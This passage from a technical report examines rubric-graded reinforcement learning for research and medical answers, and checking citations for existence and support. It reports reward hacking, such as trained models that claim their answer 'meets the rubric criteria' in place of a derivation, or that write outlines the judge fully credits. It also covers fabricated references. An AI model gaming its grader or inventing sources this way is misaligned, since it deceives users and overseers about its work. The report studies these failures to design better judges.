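Mahmoud and colleagues next compared the trained model's answers with the original model's in the medical run with the strong verifier, where marking errors were relatively rare. The panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when judging with the rubric, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when judging without it.

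The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7. The trained model gained 1.07 points on completeness but lost 0.85 on factual correctness, 1.10 on relevance and 2.91 on conciseness. Its overall rating fell by 1.02. All three judges agreed on the direction of these changes.

The rubrics help explain why. The team classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight lay on presence-based criteria, which check that an answer includes something. Only 8.6% lay on criteria about what an answer should avoid, and less than half of that concerned false statements. During training, satisfaction of the presence-based criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while satisfaction of the others fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

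Answers nearly tripled in length. Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more claims and more incorrect claims, but the proportion of claims that were wrong was essentially unrelated to the number of criteria met. This suggests that the policy's errors increased mostly because its answers contained more claims, although the team warns that these are correlations.

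Some presence-based criteria do test correctness. About half of the total weight was on specific assertions, such as the statement that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. Whoever wrote that criterion already knew the fact, so an answer that meets it says something true. The errors were in the rest of the text. With new research, nobody can write the correct result into the rubric in advance, so a criterion can only require the paper to state a result, and a paper with a false result can still meet it.

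Adding a rubric line such as "contains no incorrect statements" does not solve this. Satisfaction of the lines that required verified correctness rose slightly, from 36.2% to 39.1%, while the rubric-free judges lowered their ratings of factual correctness. The two measures cover different sets of prompts and may not be comparable, but a developer who watched only the correctness lines would have seen a small improvement.

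Judging without a rubric is also biased. The prompt told the judges to pay special attention to factual errors and to prefer a short accurate answer to a longer one with several mistakes, which gave the original model's short answers an advantage. Results also depend on the judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) repeated this kind of comparison with two other judges. In medicine, both preferred the untrained model. In science, counting only the pairs with a clear winner, one judge preferred the untrained model 90% of the time and the other 1%.

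### When to stop a run

A panel of frontier models is expensive to consult at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the self-internalization gap, which they compute from the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and let it write ten answers to each test question. They then measure how probable those answers are for the same policy with and without the rubric in view. If $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, the gap is the average over all the answers $o$ of

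$$\ell_{\text{without rubric}}(o) - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}(o).$$

The gap is normally negative. At −0.2, a typical token is about 0.82 times as probable without the rubric as with it. As the gap closes, the policy's writing without the rubric becomes more like its writing with it.

Across the four main runs, the gap tracked the panel's score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak verifier, the gap stopped closing midway, while the verifier's score kept rising until almost the end. The gap and the panel's score always peaked within 100 steps of each other. In the medical runs with the weak verifier, stopping at the gap's peak was slightly better than stopping where the training score was highest, losing at most 0.13% in panel score compared with 0.45% to 1.81%.

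This signal detects a verifier that applies the rubric badly, but not a bad rubric, because it compares the policy with the policy's own attempt to satisfy that rubric. Under the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, so a developer who relied on it would have let the run continue. By that checkpoint, the rubric-free judges were rating the answers as less accurate than the original model's.

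### Answers that assert their own correctness

The most direct way to exploit a judge that reads only the text is to claim that the answer meets the criteria. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) observed this in *OPD Before RL*, in a run on science questions. They first fine-tuned a model on answers from a larger teacher model that could read the rubric and was told to maximise the score. They then trained the fine-tuned model by reinforcement learning, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

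One question asked for the derivation of a Boltzmann distribution for particles that must keep a minimum distance from each other. The trained model gave no derivation. It wrote that it had presented the count, the partition function and the final distribution, that its answer was at least 7,000 words long, and that "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge awarded it full marks. A differently trained model wrote out formulas and scored 0.648.

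By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the answers for claims of this kind. The team had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with instructions to give no credit for such claims and to quote the text that met each criterion. The average score over all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.422. A script then removed credit where the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or merely asked for the content, which lowered the average to 0.404. Almost all the correction came from changing the judge's instructions.

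Before the regrading, every answer had full marks in 41.2% of the groups of eight answers to the same question. In those groups, the rubric gave GRPO no training signal favoring an answer with a derivation over one in which the derivation was claimed but missing.

Telling the teacher to maximise the score was not the only cause. In a second run, the team asked the teacher for a complete answer without mentioning maximisation, and the student gradually started writing outlines. When asked why solid-state drives need no defragmentation, it wrote instructions for the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss the performance implications, and the judge again gave full marks. Regrading lowered the average score in this run from 0.677 to 0.362.

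Starting reinforcement learning from a student trained by on-policy distillation largely avoided the behaviour under the same judge. In this method, the student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, so it never copies a complete answer from the teacher. After reinforcement learning, the keyword search flagged 1.7% of answers, and regrading lowered the score only from 0.894 to 0.889. The team suggests that fine-tuning had taught the first student to make these claims and that the reward then reinforced them. This fits the formula for the KL optimum, which weights each answer by its starting probability.

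Requiring a quotation is an easy improvement that any judge of research papers could adopt, but it is still a surface check. The judge confirms only that the paper contains a derivation or a number, which an agent can invent. In one regrading prompt, the team told the judge not to penalise ordinary mistakes or hallucinations, because the prompt was meant to detect missing content. The keyword search also misses claims in unexpected wording, so some inflated scores may have survived.

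### Dropping criteria at random

A policy can exploit a criterion more easily if the criterion is there at every step. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, therefore remove a random share $f$ of each rubric's criteria at every training step. With $m_k = 1$ for the criteria they keep and 0 for the rest, the reward becomes

$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k g_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}.$$

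The same reduced rubric applies to all answers to a question, so their scores remain comparable. Evaluation uses the full rubric. The judge still marks every criterion in one call, so the method requires no extra judge calls.

Suppose $f$ is one half and an answer leads its group by 4 points. If the lead comes from one criterion of weight 4, it disappears on half of the steps, but if it comes from four criteria of weight 1, it disappears entirely on only one step in sixteen. Dropout therefore makes the reward for a single trick unreliable. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

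They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tracked their progress with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much per token. The effect was clearest for the largest model on ResearchQA, a benchmark of scientific research questions. Over steps 400 to 600, the stronger judge gave it an average score of 50.4 without dropout and 57.4 with half the criteria dropped. On the hard part of HealthBench, the largest improvement at any model size was 3.0 points.

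The medical gain may be noise. The four-billion-parameter model scored 23.2 without dropout and 26.2 with it, but a second run with dropout scored 23.1. The other comparisons of dropout with no dropout, including the 7-point gain on ResearchQA, rest on single runs.

Dropout also slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. Without dropout, the largest model peaked at 67.5 on ResearchQA, about ten points above its later average with dropout. Stopping training there works better than using dropout, but a developer needs a stronger judge or a signal such as the self-internalization gap to find the peak.

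Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, so when dropout removes one criterion, another can keep rewarding the same trick. If three criteria make the same demand and ordinary dropout removes each with probability one half, all three are removed on only one step in eight. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together, so the whole demand is removed on half of the steps. Yang and colleagues report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. The 2.8-point gain comes from the medical setting, which they ran twice with each method, and compares the later runs. In the earlier runs, ordinary dropout did better by 1.1 points.

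For research papers, the more basic limit is that dropout only varies the checks already in the rubric. Criteria about citations had a pass rate below 1% with the stronger judge, with or without dropout, while the pass rate for criteria about comparisons rose from 41.9% to 55.9% in the largest model. Dropout may also fail to catch fabrication, because it works against outputs whose lead depends on a single criterion, and an invented result can satisfy the criteria on novelty, improvement and significance all at once.

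### Making criteria hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to the weighted sum. Its main experiments are also medical, where a rubric may give the same credit for a correct decision about urgency as for a reminder to drink water. If the reminder is easier to produce, the policy can get the decision wrong and make up the points elsewhere.

The proposed remedy is a protocol-level rubric. Before training, a language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. A group earns its weight only if all of its criteria hold. If $q_i = 1$ when the answer complies with criterion $i$, a group $I$ scores

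$$\tilde s_I = \prod_{i\in I} q_i.$$

Each group also has a failure clause, which describes something that cancels the credit whatever else the answer contains, such as delaying urgent care.

Multiplying the scores within a group of criteria, instead of adding them, gives the agent the most reward for improving on the criterion it fails most often. Suppose a group for a research paper contains three criteria of equal weight: the paper names the baseline, it states the gain, and both figures match the logs. The agent meets them with independent probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. Under a weighted sum, a small improvement in any of the three probabilities raises the expected score by a third of that improvement. Under the product, a small improvement in the probability of naming the baseline raises the expected score by $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ times that improvement, while the same improvement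 in the probability that the figures match the logs raises it by $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ times.

The study measured appropriateness with physician-written criteria that were not used in training, and coverage with the usual HealthBench score. The results are for a four-billion-parameter model, averaged over three training runs.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
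| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level rubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum had lost. Shorter answers recovered almost none. This is fairly direct evidence that the way the marks are combined matters, and it qualifies Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation that the loss comes from what the rubrics leave out. But about two-thirds of the loss remained, and both explanations could be true. No criterion addressed whether important advice was buried under other material, and the answers were still more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

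In medicine, the simplest alternative did as well as the full method. The judge read the whole checklist and gave one score from 1 to 10, with no groups or failure clauses. In science, neither this nor unchanged grouping recovered more than 3.2 points, while the full method recovered 7.5. On ResearchQA, the full method scored slightly below the weighted sum, at 61.1 against 62.9. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes this to ResearchQA rewarding breadth, which a literature report may also aim for. The extra compute needed for judging during training is unknown.

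In this method the judge gives a single verdict on each group, so it has to notice whether any part is missing. Mahmoud and colleagues found that failing to notice a missing part was the most common error. A developer could instead ask for a verdict on each criterion and let a program multiply them. The groups would have to be small, because each added criterion gives the judge another chance to fail a sound paper by mistake. If a judge wrongly fails a sound paper on 5% of criteria, a group of ten would reject about 40% of sound papers.

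*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also describes a test that needs no training. The researchers edited answers to 300 clinical cases and checked how the reward changed. Under the weighted sum, naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Someone building a judge of research papers could run the same kind of test on a few sound papers, for example by giving a reference the wrong authors or replacing a result with one from another run. If the score barely changes, training on it won't discourage those errors.

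### The four-line judge, rewritten

The judge in the first section could give all four points to a paper whose claims are false. Each line of the revised rubric below requires something the agent can't supply by writing more text.

| Original line | Rewritten line | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the conference template | The source files compile with the official style file, within the page limit | Seconds of computing time |
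| Has at least 20 references | Every reference matches a database record, and the cited work supports the sentence that cites it | One lookup per reference, and reading a passage for each citation |
| States a novel contribution | The judge's own search finds no earlier work with the same contribution | Several searches, and reading the closest papers |
| Reports a gain over a baseline | Logs from the machine that ran the experiment show both figures, for the same metric and test data | Access to code and logs, and the time to read them or repeat the run |

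The template line now checks correctness, but it still provides no information about the research. It works better as a requirement for grading than as a source of points, because points for formatting can offset points lost on other criteria.

The rubric line on references no longer requires a set number, so padding the bibliography only adds entries that might fail the check. Specialised citation verifiers can do the lookups, but databases have gaps and searches sometimes fail, as they did for Naboulsi. The judge needs a third verdict, "could not check", which a person or a second search can resolve. Without it, the judge would penalise papers for citing real but obscure work.

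A judge can reject a claim of novelty by finding an earlier paper that describes the same method. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove the claim, because an earlier paper may use different terms or be missing from the index. The judge should write its own queries, because an agent that supplies them can choose ones that find nothing. The judge will sometimes credit a method that somebody has already published, so the novelty criterion deserves less weight than one the judge can settle.

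The criterion that tests a paper's claimed gain brings the largest improvement and takes the most work to check. A paper should get credit for it only if the baseline, the metric, the data and both figures all match the logs, with a separate verdict on each. The logs have to come directly from the system that ran the code, because a log that the agent can edit is no better evidence than the paper itself. Even then, matching logs do not reveal a flaw in the experiment. Papers whose data or code can't be shared will fail this criterion however good the work is.

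Lee and colleagues gave a judge the code and logs of finished papers, and it took a little under half an hour per paper. The training runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* scored eight answers to each of 64 prompts at every step for 300 steps, a total of 153,600 answers. At half an hour each, checking all of them would take 76,800 hours. Checking eight drafts of a single paper before choosing one would take four hours.

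## Checking citations for existence, identity and support

The rewritten rubric requires that every reference match a database record and that the cited work support the sentence that cites it. To check this, a judge has to extract each reference, look it up, compare its details with the record, and read the relevant passage of the work. A database lookup can show within seconds whether a work exists and who wrote it, but checking whether it supports the sentence requires reading it.

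### Extracting the reference

The checker first splits each entry into fields: title, authors, venue, year and identifiers such as a DOI, the permanent code that publishers assign to a paper. Splitting catches only crude faults, such as an unfinished identifier or "Firstname Lastname" in place of an author, and it introduces errors when the input is a PDF. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (Li, Lin and Ma, 2026) notes that existing tools' parsers drop entries, cut titles and author lists in the wrong place, and occasionally invent fields. A search for a mangled title finds nothing, so a real reference looks fabricated. Li and colleagues' checker, CiteTracer, uses a model to compare the extracted text with an image of the entry and rejoin references that run across a column or page break.

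*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 111 million references and failed to match 4.9% of them in its first search. Removing entries that did not refer to academic works reduced this to 2.33%, and extracting the titles again reduced it to 1.54%. Most of the initial failures therefore came from bad input and were not evidence that a cited paper didn't exist. A developer who controls the research agent can avoid many of these failures by asking for the bibliography file instead of the PDF.

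### Looking it up in several indexes

CiteTracer starts with the searches that use the fewest resources. It first checks a local store of computer science records and references it has already verified, then follows any links in the entry, then queries eight scholarly sources, and finally searches the web. It stops as soon as one good match shows that the reference is genuine, and it doesn't reject a reference just because a search of one index fails.

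Language models often ignore this asymmetry. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested checkers on a benchmark of 2,526 genuine and faulty bibliography entries. The table gives results for the benchmark's largest public portion. Most of the models answered without searching.

| Checker | Faulty entries caught | Genuine entries wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup alone | 21.8% | 4.3% |
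| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 47.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, from memory | 91.6% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, from memory | 91.1% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 with up to five database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| Rule-based checker, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for uncertain entries | 99.0% | 3.7% |

Database access made GPT-5.1 catch more faulty entries but also flag more genuine ones, because the model tended to flag an entry as soon as one lookup returned no match. The last arrangement avoids this by sending the model only the entries that fixed rules can't resolve. *CiteCheck* (2026) also reports that structured comparison with retrieved records was 5.7 points more accurate than the best prompted model.

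The rule-based checker's result in the last row is probably optimistic. Kim and colleagues developed the checker alongside the benchmark's list of error types, and they treat its result as an upper bound. Almost all the genuine entries come from major machine-learning conferences, which the indexes cover well. Books, theses and papers in other languages would be harder to find. Most of the models working from memory also flagged too many papers published after their training data ended, which is a problem when judging research that cites recent work.

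Because this checker has a 3.7% false alarm rate, most of its flags are wrong when few references are faulty. If 1% of 10,000 references are faulty, it flags 99 of the 100 faulty references and 366 genuine ones, so about 79% of its flags are wrong. If an agent gets 20% of its references wrong, about 13% of the flags are wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that a person must review every flag.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, started with 904 suspicious references. It treated them only as possible hallucinations, because a missing match may come from a gap in the index, a parsing error or odd formatting. If an entry had no credible record, a second reviewer searched for it again. The audit counted a reference as hallucinated only if repeated searches failed and some of its details were demonstrably false.

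The opposite error is accepting a fabricated reference because an index lists it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite them. Their procedure accepts any title that several papers have cited, so it would also accept an invented work with that many citations. A judge should ask for the document or a publisher's record, and ignore citation counts.

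### Matching the title to the authors

A search for the title alone misses a common kind of fabrication, in which details from different real papers are combined into a citation for a work that doesn't exist. One accepted NeurIPS paper cites "Deepfm", a neural network for predicting clicks, as a 2015 paper by Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, traced the title to one paper and the authors, date and venue to another.

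CiteTracer therefore compares each field separately, after removing harmless differences in capitalization, punctuation and venue abbreviations. It also has a middle verdict, "potential", for cases such as a nickname, a transliterated name or a page number that no public source records. Li and colleagues report that it caught 97.1% of 957 fabricated references from papers that two conferences had rejected. The test contained no genuine references, so it doesn't measure false alarms. It also excludes any fabrications that the conferences missed.

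People disagree about how many wrong fields make a reference fabricated. GPTZero, a company that sells a citation checker, counts a reference to a real paper as fabricated if it leaves out two authors and adds one. *Testing Our Foundations* does not count a reference as fabricated for omitting authors if the rest is correct and identifies the work. Kim and colleagues found that which checker ranked first depended on how they scored references to real works with inaccurate details.

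A judge can avoid settling the dispute by reporting separately whether the entry identifies a real work and which of its fields are wrong. A wrong DOI alone is weak evidence of fabrication. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), reviewing earlier studies, notes that when models cite real works, they get the title right most often and the DOI least often. *CiteAudit* (2026), another benchmark, includes cases where the identifier belongs to a different work.

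The agent can cite a work by an internal number and let a program fetch the bibliographic record, so it doesn't have to write these fields itself. The tool in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* does this with a service from the reference manager Zotero. This removes most minor errors, and any that remain are easier to interpret.

### Opening the source and testing support

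Opening the source catches dead links and identifiers that lead to the wrong paper. Automatic tests usually check whether the web server returns a success code, but a publisher's page can return that code while showing only the abstract. An abstract may confirm a paper's main finding, but it rarely confirms a detail of its method.

The judge should then record that it could not check the citation. In training, penalizing unchecked citations as heavily as false ones would punish the agent for citing good work behind a paywall, but not penalizing them at all would let it gain by citing works the judge can't open. The judge can reduce this problem by requiring the agent to save the passage it relied on when it read the source.

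After opening a cited source, a checker needs to judge relevance and support separately. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, give the example of a sentence that calls the Taylor series a finite sum and cites an online calculus textbook. They say the textbook is relevant because it covers the Taylor series, but contradicts the claim because it defines the series as an infinite sum. The table follows this citation through the whole procedure, alongside an invented reference that GPTZero found in an accepted NeurIPS paper. That reference is "Deep learning techniques for avatar-based interaction in virtual environments", attributed to John Smith and Jane Doe, with a journal, volume, page numbers and DOI.

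| Step | Invented reference | Misgrounded reference |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | All fields are present and well formed | The link and the sentence it supports are clear |
| Look up | No index has the title, and the DOI is fake | The textbook exists |
| Match | The journal has no such article by anyone | The link leads to the textbook that the citation names |
| Open | There is nothing to open | The page loads |
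| Test support | The sentence has no source | The page is on the right topic but contradicts the sentence |

The invented reference fails at the second step, after a few quick searches. The misgrounded one fails only at the step that takes the most work, so a judge that stopped before that step would give it full marks.

The right passage can be hard to find because the evidence may be in an appendix or a table. A sentence with several citations may also need all of them for support. A judge that reads only the retrieved excerpt can reject a good citation because the support is elsewhere in the paper.

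### How much gets past existing review

Recent audits show how many bad references survive human review, which indicates how much a reviewer misses by reading only the manuscript. People wrote the audited papers, many presumably with AI tools, so the audits do not show how a training reward affects a model. Testing that requires experiments on models, such as Naboulsi's on post-training and citation prompts.

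The largest audit is by Zhao and colleagues. It covers 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers, and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post preprints before journal review. Zhao and colleagues take the stable share of unmatched references before late 2022 as the ordinary error rate and count only the excess over it, without labeling any single reference as fabricated. By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. They estimate that 146,932 hallucinated citations entered the four collections in 2025, assuming the trends continued to the end of the year.

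Subtracting the old error rate is a sensible way to handle gaps in the indexes, but assumes the rate would otherwise have stayed the same. If authors also began citing more material that the indexes cover badly, some of the excess isn't fabrication. On the other hand, the search checks only titles, so it would pass the "Deepfm" reference. Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate conservative.

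The bad references are spread thinly across papers, so checking a sample of a paper's references may miss them. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% unmatched references rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of non-existent citations pass arXiv's moderation, which does not aim to audit reference lists. Journal review caught an even smaller share. The team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated citations remained.

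A second audit, published by Topaz and colleagues as a research letter in *The Lancet*, found far fewer fabricated references in about 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they compared each reference with the record for its claimed identifier, filtered the mismatches and searched four databases for those that remained. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The rate rose from 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025. The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles* reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

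The two audits differ by more than their headline figures suggest. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so an excess of 0.27% means roughly 1,400 hallucinated references per 10,000 papers, more than 25 times the Lancet figure. The gap is probably due in part to Topaz and colleagues checking only references with a PubMed identifier, which excluded 23% of references, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). Invented papers are less likely than real ones to have such an identifier. The team's filters may also have removed some fabricated references. It estimated that 91% of the references it flagged were fabricated, but did not estimate how many it had missed, according to Practical Neurology. Both audits found a steep rise from mid-2024, but the true rate remains very uncertain.

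### Screening at conferences

GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025 and published 100 confirmed hallucinated citations from 51 papers, though the heading of its table gives 53. At least three reviewers had assessed each paper. The company has a commercial interest in a high count. Its staff checked every published case by hand, and outsiders can check them too, but a reference that nobody can find may still have been meant to cite a real work. After publication, one research team explained that it had made a mistake in generating the reference and named the real paper it had meant to cite.

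Goldman (2026) reports in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* that the NeurIPS board replied that incorrect references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. An author may have read the right paper and asked a language model only to format the entry. One bad reference therefore does not prove that a paper is bad, but it matters more when it is the only support for a claim, because the reader then has no source to consult.

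ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, screened its 2026 submissions with a system that extracted references and checked them against several databases and a web search (ICLR, 2026). The system had a significant false-positive rate. For example, it flagged papers whose non-English titles the authors had translated. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, checked the flags, and the program chairs then checked them all again. The conference rejected a flagged paper only after at least three people had examined it, and authors could appeal. Li and colleagues count 647 submissions rejected for fabricated references, about 3.3% of the 19,525 valid submissions.

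GPTZero had earlier reported 50 hallucinated citations after scanning 300 ICLR submissions. That suggests a much higher rate, but the figures are comparable only if the 300 were a fair sample. The company has since begun working with ICLR on screening.

ACL, the main conference in computational linguistics, ran its check later, on the final versions of papers already accepted for 2026. It found more than 100 that cited non-existent work, although reviewers had caught many such references in other submissions. The chairs rejected the papers, and the conference later decided that they must go through the normal resubmission process.

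### Paying only for real references

These findings make an existence check an obvious candidate for a training reward. It takes few resources to run, is mostly automatic, and an agent can't pass it by inventing a title. However, the agent could still pass by citing a real paper that doesn't support its claim.

Suppose a judge gives a sentence 1 point if it cites a real work and 0 otherwise. For a well-documented claim, the agent starts by citing a supporting paper 60% of the time, a real but irrelevant paper 20% of the time and an invented one 20% of the time. At the KL optimum with $\beta = 0.1$, invented references almost disappear. Supporting and irrelevant papers earn the same reward, so they keep their 3:1 ratio and end at 75% and 25%. Citations have improved overall, but irrelevant ones have become more common.

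When no published work supports a claim, an agent might initially invent a reference 30% of the time, cite an irrelevant paper 20% of the time, and leave the claim out or admit that it has no source the other 50%. Only the irrelevant citation earns the point, so training raises its share from 20% to almost 100%. This nearly eliminates the honest responses along with the invented references. A developer who tracked only invented references would think the problem was solved, even though the remaining errors would take more work to find.

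This prediction comes from the scoring rule, not from a training run. Miyai and colleagues found the same problem without training, since irrelevant citations remained after they stopped the invented ones. Leung and colleagues also cite an earlier benchmark of research agents in which factual support fell by about 42% as tool calls rose from 2 to 150. More searching gave the agents more real sources to cite, but their claims matched those sources less often.

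### A citation score for each claim

The alternative is to reward support as well. *DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a reward of this kind, adapted from an earlier system, to train an eight-billion-parameter model to write research reports. The model marks each cited passage with the numbers of the excerpts it retrieved. A judge then rates every claim on two scales.

Recall measures whether the excerpts support the claim: 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. Precision is 1 if the excerpts are relevant and 0 if they aren't. A claim without a citation always has a precision of 1. Its recall is 0 if the judge thinks it needs a citation and 1 if it is, say, a transition or a summary. The claim's score is the harmonic mean of the two,

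$$F_1 = \frac{2\cdot\text{recall}\cdot\text{precision}}{\text{recall}+\text{precision}},$$

which is low if either part is low. The citation reward combines the average over all claims, $\bar F_1$, with a score for format:

$$R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6\,\bar F_1 + 0.4\,vm(0.7+0.1d+0.2n).$$

Here $v$ is the share of cited source numbers that match a retrieved excerpt, and $m$ is the share of cited passages that are not trivially short. The term $d$ rewards spreading citations evenly through the report, and $n$ rewards more citations, up to six. An invented source number lowers $v$, so checking that sources exist takes almost no work. None of the format terms depends on whether a source supports the claim it is cited for.

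A report in which every claim cites a real but irrelevant excerpt can therefore still earn a citation score of 0.4. In the full reward, the citation score has a weight of 0.2, and a separate format score adds 0.04 for having any citations. Such a report can thus earn $0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.04 = 0.12$ from its citations, half of the 0.24 available if every citation supported its claim.

The average can also reward padding. If ten cited claims all score 0 and the agent adds ten transitions that need no citation, $\bar F_1$ rises from 0 to 0.5, although no claim is better supported. A developer could prevent this by averaging only over claims that need a citation. A partially supported claim also gets generous credit. With relevant excerpts, it earns 0.67, even if the unsupported part is the number that matters.

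The agent may not have exploited these weaknesses in the formula. The citation score was one part of a reward that gave half its weight to the rubric. The trained model matched or beat a comparable system that used about 13 times as much computing time in reinforcement learning, but that comparison tests the method for constructing rubrics and training questions rather than the citation score.

### Which mistakes a cheaper judge makes

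A per-claim reward requires a judge to assess support many thousands of times, so the judge's price matters. Leung and colleagues tested eight models on 624 claim-source pairs from one long report on 25 topics. They had altered about 60% of the claims, for example by changing a date or reversing cause and effect. To set the correct labels, six models proposed labels, and a person reviewed them all and settled the disagreements.

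Price did not predict accuracy. The most expensive model cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, but on factual support the differences in overall accuracy were within the margin of error. GPT-5-mini, the third-cheapest model, did best on relevance. All eight models were too strict on relevance, passing between 42.9% and 72.0% of sources when the correct figure was 79.3%.

Models with similar overall scores made very different mistakes on factual support. Leung and colleagues report how often each model wrongly rejected a good citation. The other figures below follow from that rate and the model's overall score.

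| | GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score on support ($F_1$) | 0.649 | 0.671 |
| Good citations rejected | 47% | 18% |
| Bad citations accepted | about 2% | about 14% |
| Share of accepted citations that are bad | about 16% | about 43% |

The figure in the last line is high partly because the test deliberately included few citations that supported their claims (18.4%). If good and bad citations were equally common, about 15% of the citations GPT-5.4-mini accepts would be bad.

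Leung and colleagues conclude that the main problem is that judges reject good citations, and that developers should adjust their judges' strictness before worrying about fabrication. Their conclusion fits GPT-OSS-120B, which wrongly rejected about 54 citations and wrongly accepted about 12, but not GPT-5.4-mini, which wrongly rejected about 21 and wrongly accepted about 71. Two other models also accepted more citations in total than they should have, so they must have made more wrong acceptances than wrong rejections too.

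If a judge rejects half of all good citations, the agent has less reason to look for them and may learn to cite less or hedge more. If the judge also accepts some bad citations, the agent can learn to exploit that, especially if those citations share a pattern. In this test, the models missed altered claims most often when the change was subtle, such as a half-truth, an understated number or a finding credited to the wrong person. They still rejected about 86% of these, but the test didn't include claims optimised to get past the judge.

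The judges also had an easier task than a judge of research papers would, since they checked general-knowledge claims, all from a single document, against web pages. Before using a cheap model's judgments as a reward, a developer should label a few hundred citations from the agent's papers and measure how often the model rejects good ones and accepts bad ones. The sample needs to include citations from late in training, when the agent has had time to learn which bad ones pass.

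## Whether rewarding the look of scholarship causes fabricated citations

Anyone building a judge has to know why language models invent references. If a model can't remember the source, a search tool should solve most of the problem. If the model learned from its reward to cite whether or not it has a source, the reward has to change too.

### Four explanations

The simplest explanation for fabricated citations is that the model can't recall the source and writes something plausible instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains such errors statistically. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, can learn facts that follow a pattern, such as spelling, but can't work out arbitrary ones, such as birthdays. The paper shows that the model's error rate on arbitrary facts should be at least the share of them that appear only once in its training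 text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, it should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. References are similarly arbitrary, since a paper's topic doesn't determine its third author or volume number.

Poor memory explains why the reference is wrong, but not why the model gives one instead of answering that it has none. There are three possible explanations for that. Kalai and colleagues blame scoring rules that reward a guess more than an admission of ignorance. Training may also have rewarded answers for looking well sourced. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes the general mechanism: human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers, reward models inherit that preference, and the policy learns to sound confident instead of being accurate. Finally, the model may just be following instructions when a user asks for two citations and it supplies two.

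| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor memory | Fabrication is worst where sources are obscure | Changing only the reward changes how often the model fabricates |
| Guessing pays | Giving credit for "I don't know" reduces fabrication | Such credit makes no difference |
| Looking sourced pays | Rewarding unchecked citations raises fabrication, even when nobody asks for sources | Counting citations and verifying them lead to the same behaviour |
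| Instruction-following | Fabrication rises when the prompt asks for sources | It rises just as much when the prompt doesn't ask |

The explanations can all be partly true.

### Why a guess can beat an honest blank

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than not answering. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

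Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

from answering, which is positive only if $p>t$. At $t=0.9$ a mistake costs 9 points, so answering pays only when the model is more than 90% sure.

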